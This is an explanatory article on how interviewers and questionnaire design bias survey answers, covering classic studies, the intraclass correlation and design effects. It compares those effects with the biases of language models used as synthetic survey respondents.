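# Interviewer and instrument effects in surveys, and the comparison with language models used as synthetic respondents

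## What does it mean to compare a language model with a survey instrument?

A survey estimates something about a population, such as the share of adults who approve of a government, from the answers of a sample of people. Those answers depend on what the respondents think and on how researchers collect them. An interviewer effect is any change in recorded answers caused by the interviewer rather than the respondent's own position. An instrument effect is a change caused by the wording, the order, the answer options, the layout or the survey mode (face to face, telephone, paper or web). In recent years some researchers have also given questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asked them to answer as a described person would. A model used this way is called a synthetic respondent, and its answers change when the researcher switches models.

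Survey answers can depend on who appears to be asking. *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), a study from the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago, describes an experiment on this in occupied Germany after the Second World War. The researcher Crespi put the same 36 questions to Germans using some interviewers from the military government and others from a German sponsor. Answers differed significantly at the 5% level on a third of the questions, whereas chance alone would produce about two such differences in 36. Respondents mostly gave the military government's interviewers answers more favourable to the occupation. The largest difference on each question averaged only about 6%, even though Crespi had picked questions that seemed likely to show an effect. On one question, the effect was reversed. Fewer respondents agreed that Germans incline towards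 militarism when the military government's interviewers asked, although the Americans wanted to hear agreement. Crespi's explanation was that people are polite to the authorities only as long as politeness does not reflect badly on themselves.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 31 language models on one survey item about dislike of change, answered on a five-point scale. Each model played the same 30 real people and gave 20 independent answers as each person. One model answered 2 in 552 of its 560 responses. Gemini 3 Flash used all five points, while Grok 4.3 never answered 1, although 8 of the 30 people had.

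The population stayed the same in both cases. The Germans' opinions did not depend on the sponsor, and the 30 people had already given their answers. Changing the sponsor in Crespi's study shifted the balance of reported opinion, whereas the model that nearly always answered 2 came close to the human average (1.99 against 2.07) but showed almost none of the disagreement between people.

### The measurement equation

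Survey statisticians write a recorded answer as a sum:

recorded answer = true value + systematic bias + random error

Bias is the part of the error that is in the same direction every time. *The total survey error framework*, from the textbook *Bit by Bit*, illustrates the difference between bias and variance with 1,000 imagined repetitions of one survey. The bias is the distance between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth, and the variance is how much the estimates scatter around that average.

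Suppose 50% of a population supports a policy, and something about the interview biases the estimate upward by 5 percentage points. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error, is about 50/√*n* points for a share near one half, where *n* is the number of independent answers. The typical total error is the square root of (bias² + standard error²).

| Answers | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
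|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Collecting a hundred times as many answers reduced the random error to a tenth but did not change the bias. The larger survey is also more misleading, because a typical 95% interval from 10,000 answers runs from 54% to 56% and excludes the true value, while one from 100 answers runs from about 45% to 65% and contains it.

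This arithmetic matters for synthetic respondents because they are so cheap that a researcher can make *n* as large as she likes. *Bit by Bit* makes the general point that a procedure with a small bias and a small variance can beat an unbiased one with a large variance, and this is the best argument for using synthetic respondents. An unbiased poll of 100 people has a typical error of 5 points, while 10,000 synthetic answers with a bias of 2 points would have a typical error of about 2.1. But it is hard to know whether the bias is 2 points or 12, and collecting more synthetic answers will not reveal it, however many there are.

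Random error has more than one source. In 1964, according to *The Twelfth Morris Hansen Lecture*, Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker split the error of a sample proportion into bias, sampling variance and response variance. Sampling variance comes from which people happen to be in the sample, and response variance from the same person answering the same question differently on another occasion. Interviewers add to random error when each shifts answers in a slightly different direction, which is called interviewer variance.

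The "true value" is the least well-defined term in the equation. When Crespi asked Germans about their major worries, they tended to tell the military government's interviewers about difficulties that the military government could do something about. Crespi thought these answers and those given to other interviewers were both valid, each within its own frame of reference. While a person's vote or age is a fact, the true value for many attitudes is closer to a convention, namely the answer that the person would give under conditions researchers have agreed to treat as standard.

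### Total survey error

Interviewers and questionnaires are two of the sources of error covered by the total survey error framework, which Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, call the central organizing structure of survey methodology. The framework separates errors of representation from errors of measurement. Errors of representation concern who answers. The list from which researchers draw the sample may omit people, and some of those selected may refuse. Errors of measurement concern what researchers learn from those who do answer. Either kind can produce bad estimates on its own. In a diagram of the framework, Tom Smith, in *Total Survey Error*, lists interviewer, respondent, instrument, medium and setting as separate sources of error in data collection, but this leaves open which of them a language model would replace.

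Groves and Lyberg acknowledge the framework's limits. Estimating each component of error takes a demanding study design, and most surveys never attempt it. The framework's lasting value is in planning, where it helps researchers balance costs against errors. Survey research therefore offers partly a set of measured quantities and partly a checklist.

### What a language model does with a question

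A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. For example, "home" is much more probable than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less probable after "Can you eat". To produce a sentence, the program selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

A multiple-choice question works the same way. The researcher supplies the question and four options labelled A to D, and the model might assign 10% to A, 55% to B, 30% to C and 5% to D. The program then draws one letter according to those probabilities, so a second run can produce a different answer. With a setting called temperature turned low, the program draws B nearly every time, and with it turned high, the other letters appear more often. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researcher may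 also set how much reasoning they do.

The persona is a description of a person that the researcher places before the question, for example "I am a 45-year-old woman, I attend church weekly, and I am a strong Republican". It changes the model's output probabilities because they depend on the preceding text.

Developers train a base model only to predict text. They produce a post-trained model by training a base model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. A base model continues a survey interview as it would any other document, so researchers have to write a prompt whose natural continuation is an answer. They can instruct a post-trained model directly to play the respondent.

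### The first synthetic samples

The historical starting point is *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2020. The study drew on thousands of real participants in US surveys, chiefly the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. The researchers turned each participant's recorded answers into a short first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and whether the person discussed politics with family and friends. The backstories for 2012 and 2016 also included state of residence and patriotism about the flag. The researchers then added an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the two candidates' names. They called the result a silicon sample.

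Without correction, a language model reflects the mix of people who write on the internet, which is not the mix in the electorate. Argyle and colleagues therefore took backstories from a nationally representative survey and used GPT-3 only to estimate *P*(*V* | *B*), the distribution of votes *V* given a backstory *B*. In the terms of total survey error, they relied on real people for representation and on GPT-3 for measurement. They write that the correction works only if the model gets this conditional distribution right.

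"Out of One, Many" defines algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output mirror those in human groups. It gives four criteria: readers should be unable to tell the generated answers from human ones; they should be able to infer the backstory given to the model from its answer; the answer should follow naturally from that backstory; and the associations between variables should match those in human data. The paper sets no numerical threshold for any of these criteria and instead calls for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

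The voting results looked good. The last two columns of the table give the share of respondents for whom GPT-3 assigned the higher probability to the candidate they reported voting for.

| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Difference (points) | Same vote, everyone | Same vote, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | −1.3 | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | −4.5 | 87% | 62% |
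| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | +6.0 | 89% | 53% |

In a further test, GPT-3 produced a person's twelfth survey answer from the other eleven. The associations between pairs of answers were about as strong as in the human data, with a mean difference of −0.026 on a measure from 0 to 1.

Two features of the table deserve more weight than they got at the time. First, the backstory included party identification, which nearly determines how strong partisans vote. Agreement reached 97% for them but was close to chance for independents. Argyle and colleagues reasonably reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. Second, 2020 had the highest agreement but also the largest error in the average. The backstories came from the same survey's respondents, so that 6-point gap is measurement error. It runs in the opposite direction from the gaps in 2012 and 2016, so subtracting the earlier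 bias could not have corrected the 2020 estimate.

Later studies found much larger problems. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, compared ChatGPT's answers with the ANES. The averages again came close, but the answers varied less than those of real people, the estimated relationships between variables often differed significantly from the human ones, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. The study was a warning, but according to Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026), subsequent research has mostly cited it as evidence of success with averages.

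Even the average answers from language models do not always match those of real respondents. G. Elliott Morris and the polling firm Verasight compared several models with a real poll on approval of President Trump and voting intention for Congress. The models' estimates were off by between 4 and 23 percentage points, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). Verasight sells surveys of real people and has an interest in the outcome, but the Pew Research Center, which also polls the public, reached a similar conclusion. Its report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's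 GPT-5.4, in a quick and a slow mode, and the results from both still diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

Some results are more favorable to synthetic respondents. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that synthetic data had a typical error of 8.3 points on the winning margin across 14 races, not far above the 6.4 points for averages of real polls. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method from the firm PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that reproduced how consumers ranked product ideas in 57 surveys, at about 90% of the reliability with which people reproduce their own rankings. Rankings are easier to reproduce than scores, since a bias that raises every product's score equally doesn't change the order.

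### Model-induced response bias

Model-induced response bias is the systematic shift in synthetic answers caused by the model and its settings when personas and questions are held fixed. Repeated runs are needed to separate this shift from random variation between runs. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) gives an example from a workplace questionnaire on a five-point scale. Across 114 synthetic workers, different models gave the same answer to an item only 34.1% of the time. The researchers ran each model three times for 32 of these workers. Answers from different models differed by 0.754 points on average, which was 0.423 points more than repeated answers from the same model, so random variation accounts for less than half of the disagreement.

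The definition of model-induced response bias includes settings because researchers choose them, often with little guidance. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices: the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and the way of sampling answers on a scale. Demographic information is part of the persona, so changing it falls outside the definition, although it can also affect the result.

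Measuring the size of a model's bias requires answers from real people, not just a comparison with another model. If one model puts support for a policy at 45% and another puts it at 55% for the same personas, at least one is wrong by 5 points or more, but the two figures don't show which. If both arrive at 55%, they may share a bias. Crespi was in the same position, with two sponsors and no independent record of what Germans thought.

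Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for a long time. Statistics Sweden (1987) lists a 1929 work by Rice among the early references on survey error and mentions extensive studies of interviewer effects at the London School of Economics in the 1950s. *More Parameters Than Populations* (Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) reviews 189 papers on language models in survey research and concludes that the field's expertise in sources of error puts it in a good position to guide the use of these models. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* starts from a different premise, that synthetic samples are "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". An interviewer distorts a real person's answer, and most of the classical methods assume that there is such a person. Nearly a century of work on interviewers and questionnaires can therefore guide researchers on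 model-induced response bias only to the extent that it still applies when no person answers.

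## How do interviewers change the answers people give?

Interviewers affect survey results in three ways. Respondents react to what they notice about the interviewer, such as race, sex or age. Interviewers also behave differently from one another. Some reword questions or prompt for the answer they expect, and a few invent entire interviews. And each interviewer persuades a somewhat different set of people to take part. West and Blom (2017), in *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, reviewed the research on each task interviewers carry out, from contacting people to processing the data, and on the errors that can arise in each.

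### What respondents notice

The best-known evidence on the interviewer's race comes from Detroit in 1968. Howard Schuman and Jean Converse (1971) compared what black residents told black and white interviewers. According to the archive record, ICPSR's *Detroit Area Study, 1968*, researchers completed 619 interviews from a probability sample of black households, a response rate of 82.9%. The interviewer's race mattered most on questions about militant protest and hostility to whites, and respondents expressed more trust in white people when the interviewer was white. Race made little difference to reports of discrimination, living conditions or personal background. The questionnaire, Detroit Area Study's *A Study of Experiences and Problems in Detroit* (1968), opens with questions about living conditions, including neighbourhood problems such as poor street cleaning, a lack of safe play areas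 and neglected housing.

Crespi's results in occupied Germany were similar. It is rude to tell a white interviewer that you distrust white people, but not to complain to her about street cleaning. The Detroit comparison cannot show which interviewers got truthful answers, however. Black respondents may have softened their views for white interviewers, exaggerated them for black interviewers, or done both.

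Interviewers also affect answers in ways that politeness does not explain. Davis and Silver (2003) found that black respondents gave fewer correct answers to factual questions about politics when the interviewer was white. They linked this to stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse on a test when they fear confirming a low opinion of their group. Anderson, Silver and Abramson (1988) found that black respondents were more likely to vote in an election if a black interviewer had questioned them beforehand, so the interview seems to have changed their behavior as well as their answers.

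In a 1964 study by Williams of black respondents, a racial difference between interviewer and respondent became a possible source of bias only if the respondent perceived a large social distance or found the questions threatening (cited in Wiggins, 1990, *A methodological investigation of non sampling error*). Differences in sex and age may work similarly. For example, a woman may feel more pressure to give a respectable answer to a man, and a young person may answer an older interviewer differently.

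Telephone respondents have to guess the interviewer's race. Pew Research Center (2017) asked 3,769 adults to do so at the end of a 2016 survey on race relations, and many guessed wrong. Gallup reports that 68% of respondents guessed correctly in one of its race surveys. It compared answers by the race respondents perceived, which is sensible because a characteristic they do not notice can hardly affect their answers. However, this also weakens the evidence, because a polling firm can assign interviewers at random but cannot assign guesses. Someone who has just spoken frankly about race may conclude that the interviewer shares her race, in which case her answers influenced her guess rather than the reverse.

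### What interviewers do

The sociologist Stuart Rice described the effect of interviewers' expectations in 1929. Interviewers had asked destitute men how they came to be poor. One interviewer, a prohibitionist, tended to record drink as the cause, while another, a socialist, tended to record industrial conditions.

Survey organisations responded to these problems by standardising the interview. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, list the usual rules. Interviewers should read each question exactly as written, record the answer as given, follow up an inadequate answer without suggesting a better one, and acknowledge an adequate answer. In practice, interviewers misread questions, ask leading follow-ups and depart from neutrality, any of which may affect the answers.

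*Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) describes an interview in which the interviewer asked whether anyone in the respondent's household had a business. She mentioned a man who had done some gardening on the side since retiring. The interviewer asked whether he had a listing in the telephone directory, then suggested that the gardening was "technically" not a business. The respondent agreed, although she still wanted the gardening to count as work. Another interviewer might well have recorded that the household had a business.

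The same study shows how much professional interviewers differ. The researchers asked 11 interviewers from the US Census Bureau to work as they normally would, and found departures from strict standardisation in 50 of 254 exchanges. One interviewer never departed from the rules, while three departed from them on at least four of the 12 questions in every interview. Interviewers also change over time. Wiggins cites work by Cannell and colleagues in which the performance of both experienced and inexperienced interviewers began to decline soon after training. Olson and colleagues report that interviewers speed up as they gain experience.

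### Measuring interviewer variance

When one interviewer records 60% support for a policy and another records 45%, the interviewers may have affected the results, or they may have met people with different views. Wiggins explains the problem with an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. If interviewer A does all the work in one zone of a city and B does all the work in another, any difference between their results could come from the interviewers or the zones. If both work in both zones and addresses are assigned to them at random, any difference can come only from the interviewers or chance.

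In an interpenetrating design, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis described in 1946, each interviewer receives a random part of the same sample, so the parts differ only by chance. This costs more in travel and supervision than sending interviewers to the nearest addresses. Without random assignment, ordinary differences between respondents can look like interviewer effects. *The anchoring method*, an article on estimating interviewer effects in surveys that lack such a design, gives the example of day-shift interviewers who reach more older people. Their respondents' answers resemble one another even if every interviewer behaves identically.

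In 1962 the statistician Leslie Kish applied the standard analysis of variance to this problem. His model splits each answer into three parts:

recorded answer = overall average + interviewer's shift + remainder

The remainder includes the real differences between respondents. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from the interviewers' shifts:

ρ = variance of shifts / (variance of shifts + variance of remainders)

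A value of 0 means interviewers do not differ systematically, and a value of 1 means the answer depends entirely on who asks.

Values of ρ look small even when interviewers differ considerably. If half of all respondents say yes to a yes/no question, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a ρ of 0.02 corresponds to a variance between interviewers of 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. The square root of 0.005 is about 0.07, so interviewers typically shift the result up or down by about 7 percentage points.

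To estimate ρ, researchers must separate these shifts from chance. If each interviewer questions 50 people, chance alone would make the percentage saying yes vary by about 7 points between interviewers. With ρ at 0.02, the variation rises to about 10 points. Researchers estimate the interviewers' part by subtracting the variation expected from chance, so the estimate can be negative when the real effect is small. Wiggins lists published estimates as low as −0.03. With only a few interviewers, it is hard to tell a variation of 10 points from one of 7. Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, examined nine surveys and found that individual estimates were unstable with the usual 30 to 40 interviewers. They therefore pooled estimates across questions and surveys, and got somewhat smaller values than earlier research had.

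The table shows some of the early results that Kish brought together, as Wiggins reproduces them.

| Study | Interviewers | Questions | Range of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kish, first study | 20 | 46 variables | 0 to 0.07 |
| Kish, second study | 9 | 48 variables | 0 to 0.05 |
| Percy Gray | 20 | 8 factual items | 0 to 0.02 |
| Percy Gray | 20 | Neighbours' noise | 0 to 0.08 |
| Percy Gray | 20 | 8 items about illness | 0 to 0.11 |
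| US census, 1950 | 705 | 31 age and sex items | 0 to 0.005 |
| US census, 1950 | 705 | 35 difficult items | 0.005 to 0.05 |

Olson and colleagues report values from 0.001 to above 0.20 across the wider literature, with medians typically below 0.02. Stefkovics and Ligeti, in *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, note that earlier evidence suggests attitudinal, sensitive, complex and open-ended questions are the most vulnerable. The table fits this pattern only loosely. Answers about age and sex hardly vary with the interviewer, but questions about illness reach higher values than questions about noise, even though illness sounds more factual.

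### The design effect

A small ρ can do a lot of damage because an interviewer's shift affects every answer that she collects. Suppose each interviewer conducts *m* interviews and a single answer has variance σ². If the answers were independent, the variance of their total would be *m*σ². But any two answers collected by the same interviewer share the same shift, which adds ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the total by *m*² gives the variance of one interviewer's average:

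variance = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. It compares the survey with one that uses a different interviewer for every respondent, according to guidance from the University of Michigan. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision.

For example, suppose 20 interviewers conduct 50 interviews each, and the intra-interviewer correlation ρ is 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so the 1,000 interviews have an effective sample size of 1,000/1.98, or about 505. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is about 4.4 points, but an analyst who ignores the clustering will report about 3.1.

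The same total could come from a larger team, or the same team could do more work:

| Interviewers | Interviews each | Total interviews | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.98 | 505 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.18 | 847 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 10.98 | 911 |

If the same 20 interviewers do ten times as many interviews, the effective sample size rises only from 505 to 911. It can never exceed the number of interviewers divided by ρ, here 20/0.02 = 1,000, so beyond a certain point only more interviewers will help. This limit matters for the comparison with language models because there are few different models.

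Kish's two studies show why ρ alone is a poor guide to how much interviewers inflate the variance of survey estimates. The first had 462 respondents and 20 interviewers, or about 23 interviews each, so the highest ρ of 0.07 gives a design effect of about 2.5. The second had 489 respondents but only nine interviewers. Its highest ρ was only 0.05, but the design effect reaches about 3.7 because each interviewer did more than twice as many interviews.

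Interviewers affect results for subgroups less, because each interviewer questions fewer people in a subgroup. If only five of an interviewer's 50 respondents are young men, the design effect for young men is 1 + 4 × 0.02 = 1.08. Kish also found that interviewers had little effect on comparisons between subgroups. An interviewer who raises everyone's answer by the same amount leaves the gap between men and women unchanged, though one who affects men and women differently would change it.

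### Biases that interviewers share

The intraclass correlation (ρ) measures differences between interviewers, so it cannot detect a bias they share. If every interviewer raises reported support for a policy by 5 points, the average rises by 5 points, but the differences between interviewers stay the same, and so do ρ and the design effect.

The Detroit findings suggest how this could happen. In a hypothetical survey, 55% of black respondents say yes to a question when a white person asks and 45% when a black person asks. If half the interviewers are white and half are black, each group's result is 5 points from the overall average of 50%. The variance between interviewers is 0.05² = 0.0025, which is 1% of the total variance of 0.25, so a 10-point gap produces an unremarkable ρ of 0.01. If all the interviewers are white, the gap disappears from the data and ρ falls to 0, so the survey looks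 more precise even though its result has moved from 50% to 55%.

An interpenetrating design can't reveal a bias that all of a survey's interviewers share, because it only divides respondents among those interviewers. To find a shared bias, researchers need a different kind of interviewer, as in Detroit and in Crespi's study, or a record of the true answers. Such records exist for facts such as age or employment, but not for trust in white people.

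### Who agrees to take part

Interviewers' results can also differ because different people agree to talk to them. Refusal rates vary widely between interviewers, and Olson and colleagues report that interviewers' voices and their behaviour when asking for an interview both affect this. In the total survey error framework, this is an error of representation, since nobody's answer has changed. But it still makes the answers one interviewer collects more alike, which raises ρ.

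Random assignment does not remove this error, because the people who agree to be interviewed can still differ between interviewers even when the people assigned to them are comparable. West and Olson (2010) could separate the two sources of variation because they had a telephone survey in which cases were assigned to interviewers almost at random, and the sample came from divorce records that gave the true values.

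Suppose a survey asks how long people's marriages lasted. The true average is 10 years among the people assigned to each interviewer, but one interviewer's respondents report an average of 12. If records show that these respondents' marriages did last 12 years on average, she measured correctly but recruited people with longer marriages. If records show 10 years, her respondents overstated how long their marriages lasted. The usual calculation of ρ uses only the reported answers, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

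West and Olson found that substantial differences in reported values between interviewers could arise because the interviewers recruited different people. Earlier studies may therefore have wrongly attributed some such differences to interviewers influencing answers.

A telephone survey is a limited test, however. West, Kreuter and Jaenichen (2013), in *"Interviewer" Effects in Face-to-Face Surveys*, point out that interviewer effects are usually much smaller in centralised telephone surveys, and that several interviewers often call the same person before one obtains an interview or a final refusal. That makes it hard to attribute recruitment to one interviewer. In a later face-to-face experiment, West, Conrad and Kreuter randomly assigned employed people to interviewers and checked their answers against official records. Recruitment contributed to interviewer variance on some measures, particularly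 age, but measurement error tended to contribute more.

### Should interviewers explain the question?

Standardisation is meant to reduce interviewer variance by making interviewers interchangeable. The anthropologists Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, objected that a standardised interview relies on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial parts of it. In conversation, a person who does not understand a question can ask what it means, but a strictly standardised interviewer may only repeat the question or say something like "whatever it means to you". The essay *Survey interviews as talk in interaction* responds that interaction is an inescapable part of interviewing, so the lesson of their article cannot be to remove it.

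In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) use a question from a US employment survey to illustrate the disagreement over how to get comparable answers. Interviewers ask respondents whether they had more than one job last week. A babysitter who works for several families may not know what to say. The official definition counts this as one job. Defenders of strict standardisation want the interviewer to leave the decision to the respondent, because any help could influence the answer and all respondents should hear the same words. Supporters of conversational interviewing want the interviewer to explain the definition, because respondents may understand the same words differently.

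Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, tested the two approaches in a laboratory. Professional interviewers telephoned respondents and asked 12 questions from government surveys about jobs, housing and purchases. Respondents answered for fictional people, using floor plans, receipts and descriptions of work, so the researchers knew the correct answer to every question. The interviewers never saw these materials. The official definition applied straightforwardly in half of the cases (Pat babysits for one family) and less obviously in the other half (Pat babysits for several).

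On the straightforward cases, accuracy was almost perfect with either approach. On the complicated ones, 27% of answers were correct in strictly standardised interviews and 87% in conversational ones, according to the fuller report by Schober and colleagues. Accuracy more than tripled, a gain of 60 percentage points, though the original paper describes it as an increase of almost 60 percent. Conversational interviews also took longer, with a median of 11.47 minutes compared with 3.41 for standardised ones.

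The fuller report also covers compromises, in which interviewers either read out official definitions word for word or explained only when respondents asked. These interviews took between 7.4 and 7.8 minutes. Waiting for respondents to ask worked less well than also volunteering an explanation, apparently because people often do not realise they have misunderstood. Where help was available, respondents asked for it in only 47% of the complicated cases.

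The results show a weakness in using ρ to judge the quality of interviewing. If every interviewer follows the standardised procedure and refuses to say whether a lamp counts as furniture, respondents with lamps will tend to make the same mistake whoever asks them. The procedure then produces another shared bias, and interviewer variance could be close to zero while most of those answers are wrong.

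Half the cases in the laboratory studies were complicated by design, so the gain from conversational interviewing in a real survey depends on how often such cases occur. Conrad and Schober therefore had 227 people from a national sample answer the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. The first interview was standardised for everyone. The second was conversational for 109 people, chosen at random, and standardised again for the other 118. People changed their answers more often when the second interview was conversational, and their explanations fitted the official definitions better. Real respondents thus misunderstand such questions even after agencies have pretested them.

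The main fear about conversational interviewing was that giving interviewers more freedom would make them differ more from one another. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, tested this in a national face-to-face survey. Conversational interviewing improved the answers without substantially or frequently increasing ρ, the correlation among answers collected by the same interviewer. The stronger objection is therefore that it takes longer.

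A rough calculation with the laboratory figures shows when conversational interviewing is worth the extra time. The time needed for 1,000 standardised interviews would allow only about 297 conversational ones, which raises the standard error of a result near 50% from 1.6 points to 2.9. Suppose 10% of respondents have complicated circumstances and all mistakes run in the same direction. Standardised interviews then have a bias of 7.3 points and a typical total error of 7.5, compared with 1.3 and 3.2 for conversational ones. If only 1% have complicated circumstances, the standardised survey is more accurate, with a total error of 1.7 points compared with 2.9. The two methods have the same total error when about 3.4% of respondents have complicated circumstances. That figure would be lower if interviewers also spent time travelling or finding people at home, because longer conversations would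 then add proportionally less to the total time per interview.

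## How do wording, order and survey mode change the answers?

Interviewers in a survey all read out the same questionnaire, so comparing them cannot reveal an instrument effect. Researchers look for one with split-ballot experiments, in which they give two versions of a question to random halves of a sample. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the question caused the difference.

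*The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, gives the standard account of how people answer survey questions. A respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant information from memory, forms a judgment and reports an answer. Someone asked how often she saw a doctor last year has to decide whether a dentist counts, recall the visits, add them up and fit the total to the answer options. She may also leave out a visit that embarrasses her. Errors can occur at each step, and the recorded answer seldom shows where they occurred.

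### Understanding the question

People often understand a question differently from the researcher who wrote it. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe a study that asked 246 people what proportion of their evening viewing time they spent on news programmes. Very few knew what "proportion" meant, and only one knew how to work it out. In a similar question about advertisements, many people thought "weekday" included Saturday. Precise definitions do not always help. A check on the 1966 sample census of England and Wales found that one householder in six had reported the wrong number of rooms, mainly because people counted rooms in their own way instead of following the official definition.

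In the best-known wording experiment, Donald Rugg (1941) compared asking Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy with asking whether it should forbid them. Not allowing something and forbidding it mean the same thing, yet among people who gave an opinion, 75% would not allow the speeches and only 54% would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, when far fewer Americans wanted to restrict such speeches, and still found a gap of roughly 20 points.

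Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. On that account, the effect would arise at the first step, because the two words convey different things. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz (1986) proposed instead that indifferent people say no to both questions, because they want neither to ban the speeches nor to endorse them. Rugg's figures are consistent with this. If 46% would not forbid the speeches and 75% would not allow them, at least 21% would say no to both.

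### Retrieving information and forming a judgment

Memory errors can raise or lower the number of events people report. People forget events, but they also remember old events as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call telescoping. According to Kalton and Schuman, telescoping tends to be the larger error when a question covers a short period, and forgetting when it covers a long one.

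The questionnaire can also affect how hard people search their memories. In one small study, Charles Cannell and his colleagues told some respondents to think carefully, commented on how well they were answering and asked them to promise to be accurate. Of these respondents, 86% said they had watched television the day before, compared with 66% in an ordinary interview. But they reported reading 2.9 books in three months, compared with 5.3. People probably under-report television and exaggerate their reading, so both sets of answers look more accurate, though the researchers had no records to check them against.

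Earlier questions can change the judgment a respondent forms. In a 1948 survey reported by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley (1950), interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries, and whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. Support for admitting Communist reporters was 37% when that question came first and 73% when it came second. Support for admitting American reporters fell from 90% when that question came first to 66% when it came second. The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just claimed a right for their own side feel obliged to grant it to the other, and people who have just refused it to the other side feel less able to claim it for their own.

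Schuman and Presser repeated this experiment in 1980 and found that 55% would admit Communist reporters when that question came first and 75% when it came second. A survey that always asked it first would have measured an 18-point rise in tolerance over 32 years, compared with only 2 points if it always came second. Two questionnaires can therefore show different trends even when each is kept the same over time, which is the standard advice for measuring change.

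Question order sometimes changes the answers to only one of two questions. Schuman and Presser asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. About 61% said yes when this question came first, but 48% did when it followed a question about abortion in the case of a serious defect in the baby. Answers to the question about the defect were much the same in either position. Perhaps not wanting more children seems a weaker reason after people have considered a more serious one. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark et al., 2020) tested for both kinds of order effect among 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries. Both occurred outside the United States, and the strength of the evenhandedness effect varied with national culture.

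Answer options can also influence a judgment. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1985) asked 132 German adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from six options ranging from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's options ranged from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". Only 16% of the first group reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% of the second. The researchers' explanation was that people assume the middle of the scale describes a typical viewer and estimate where they stand in comparison, rather than counting the hours. With so few respondents, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 7 and 36 points.

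### Reporting an answer

The answer format limits what respondents can report. Schuman and Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. When respondents chose from a list of five options, 59% picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. When they answered in their own words, only 21% said something comparable, and nearly 60% of all answers fitted none of the five options. Men valued pay and advancement more than women did in the list version, but not in the open version.

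Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which researchers call acquiescence. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime in the United States, and another whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Agreeing with the first statement should mean the same as disagreeing with the second, but 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second. Leaving aside people with no opinion, this implies that at least 16% would have agreed with both. Acquiescence cannot explain the "forbid" and "allow" results, because it would have made people more likely to say yes to each question and so narrowed the gap.

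In *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys*, Krosnick (1991) attributed acquiescence and several other effects to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough. Working through all four steps of answering a question takes effort, and respondents gain little from it, so many give an answer that is good enough. They may choose the first acceptable option, agree with any assertion in the question, favour keeping things as they are, give every item in a list the same rating, say "don't know" or pick at random.

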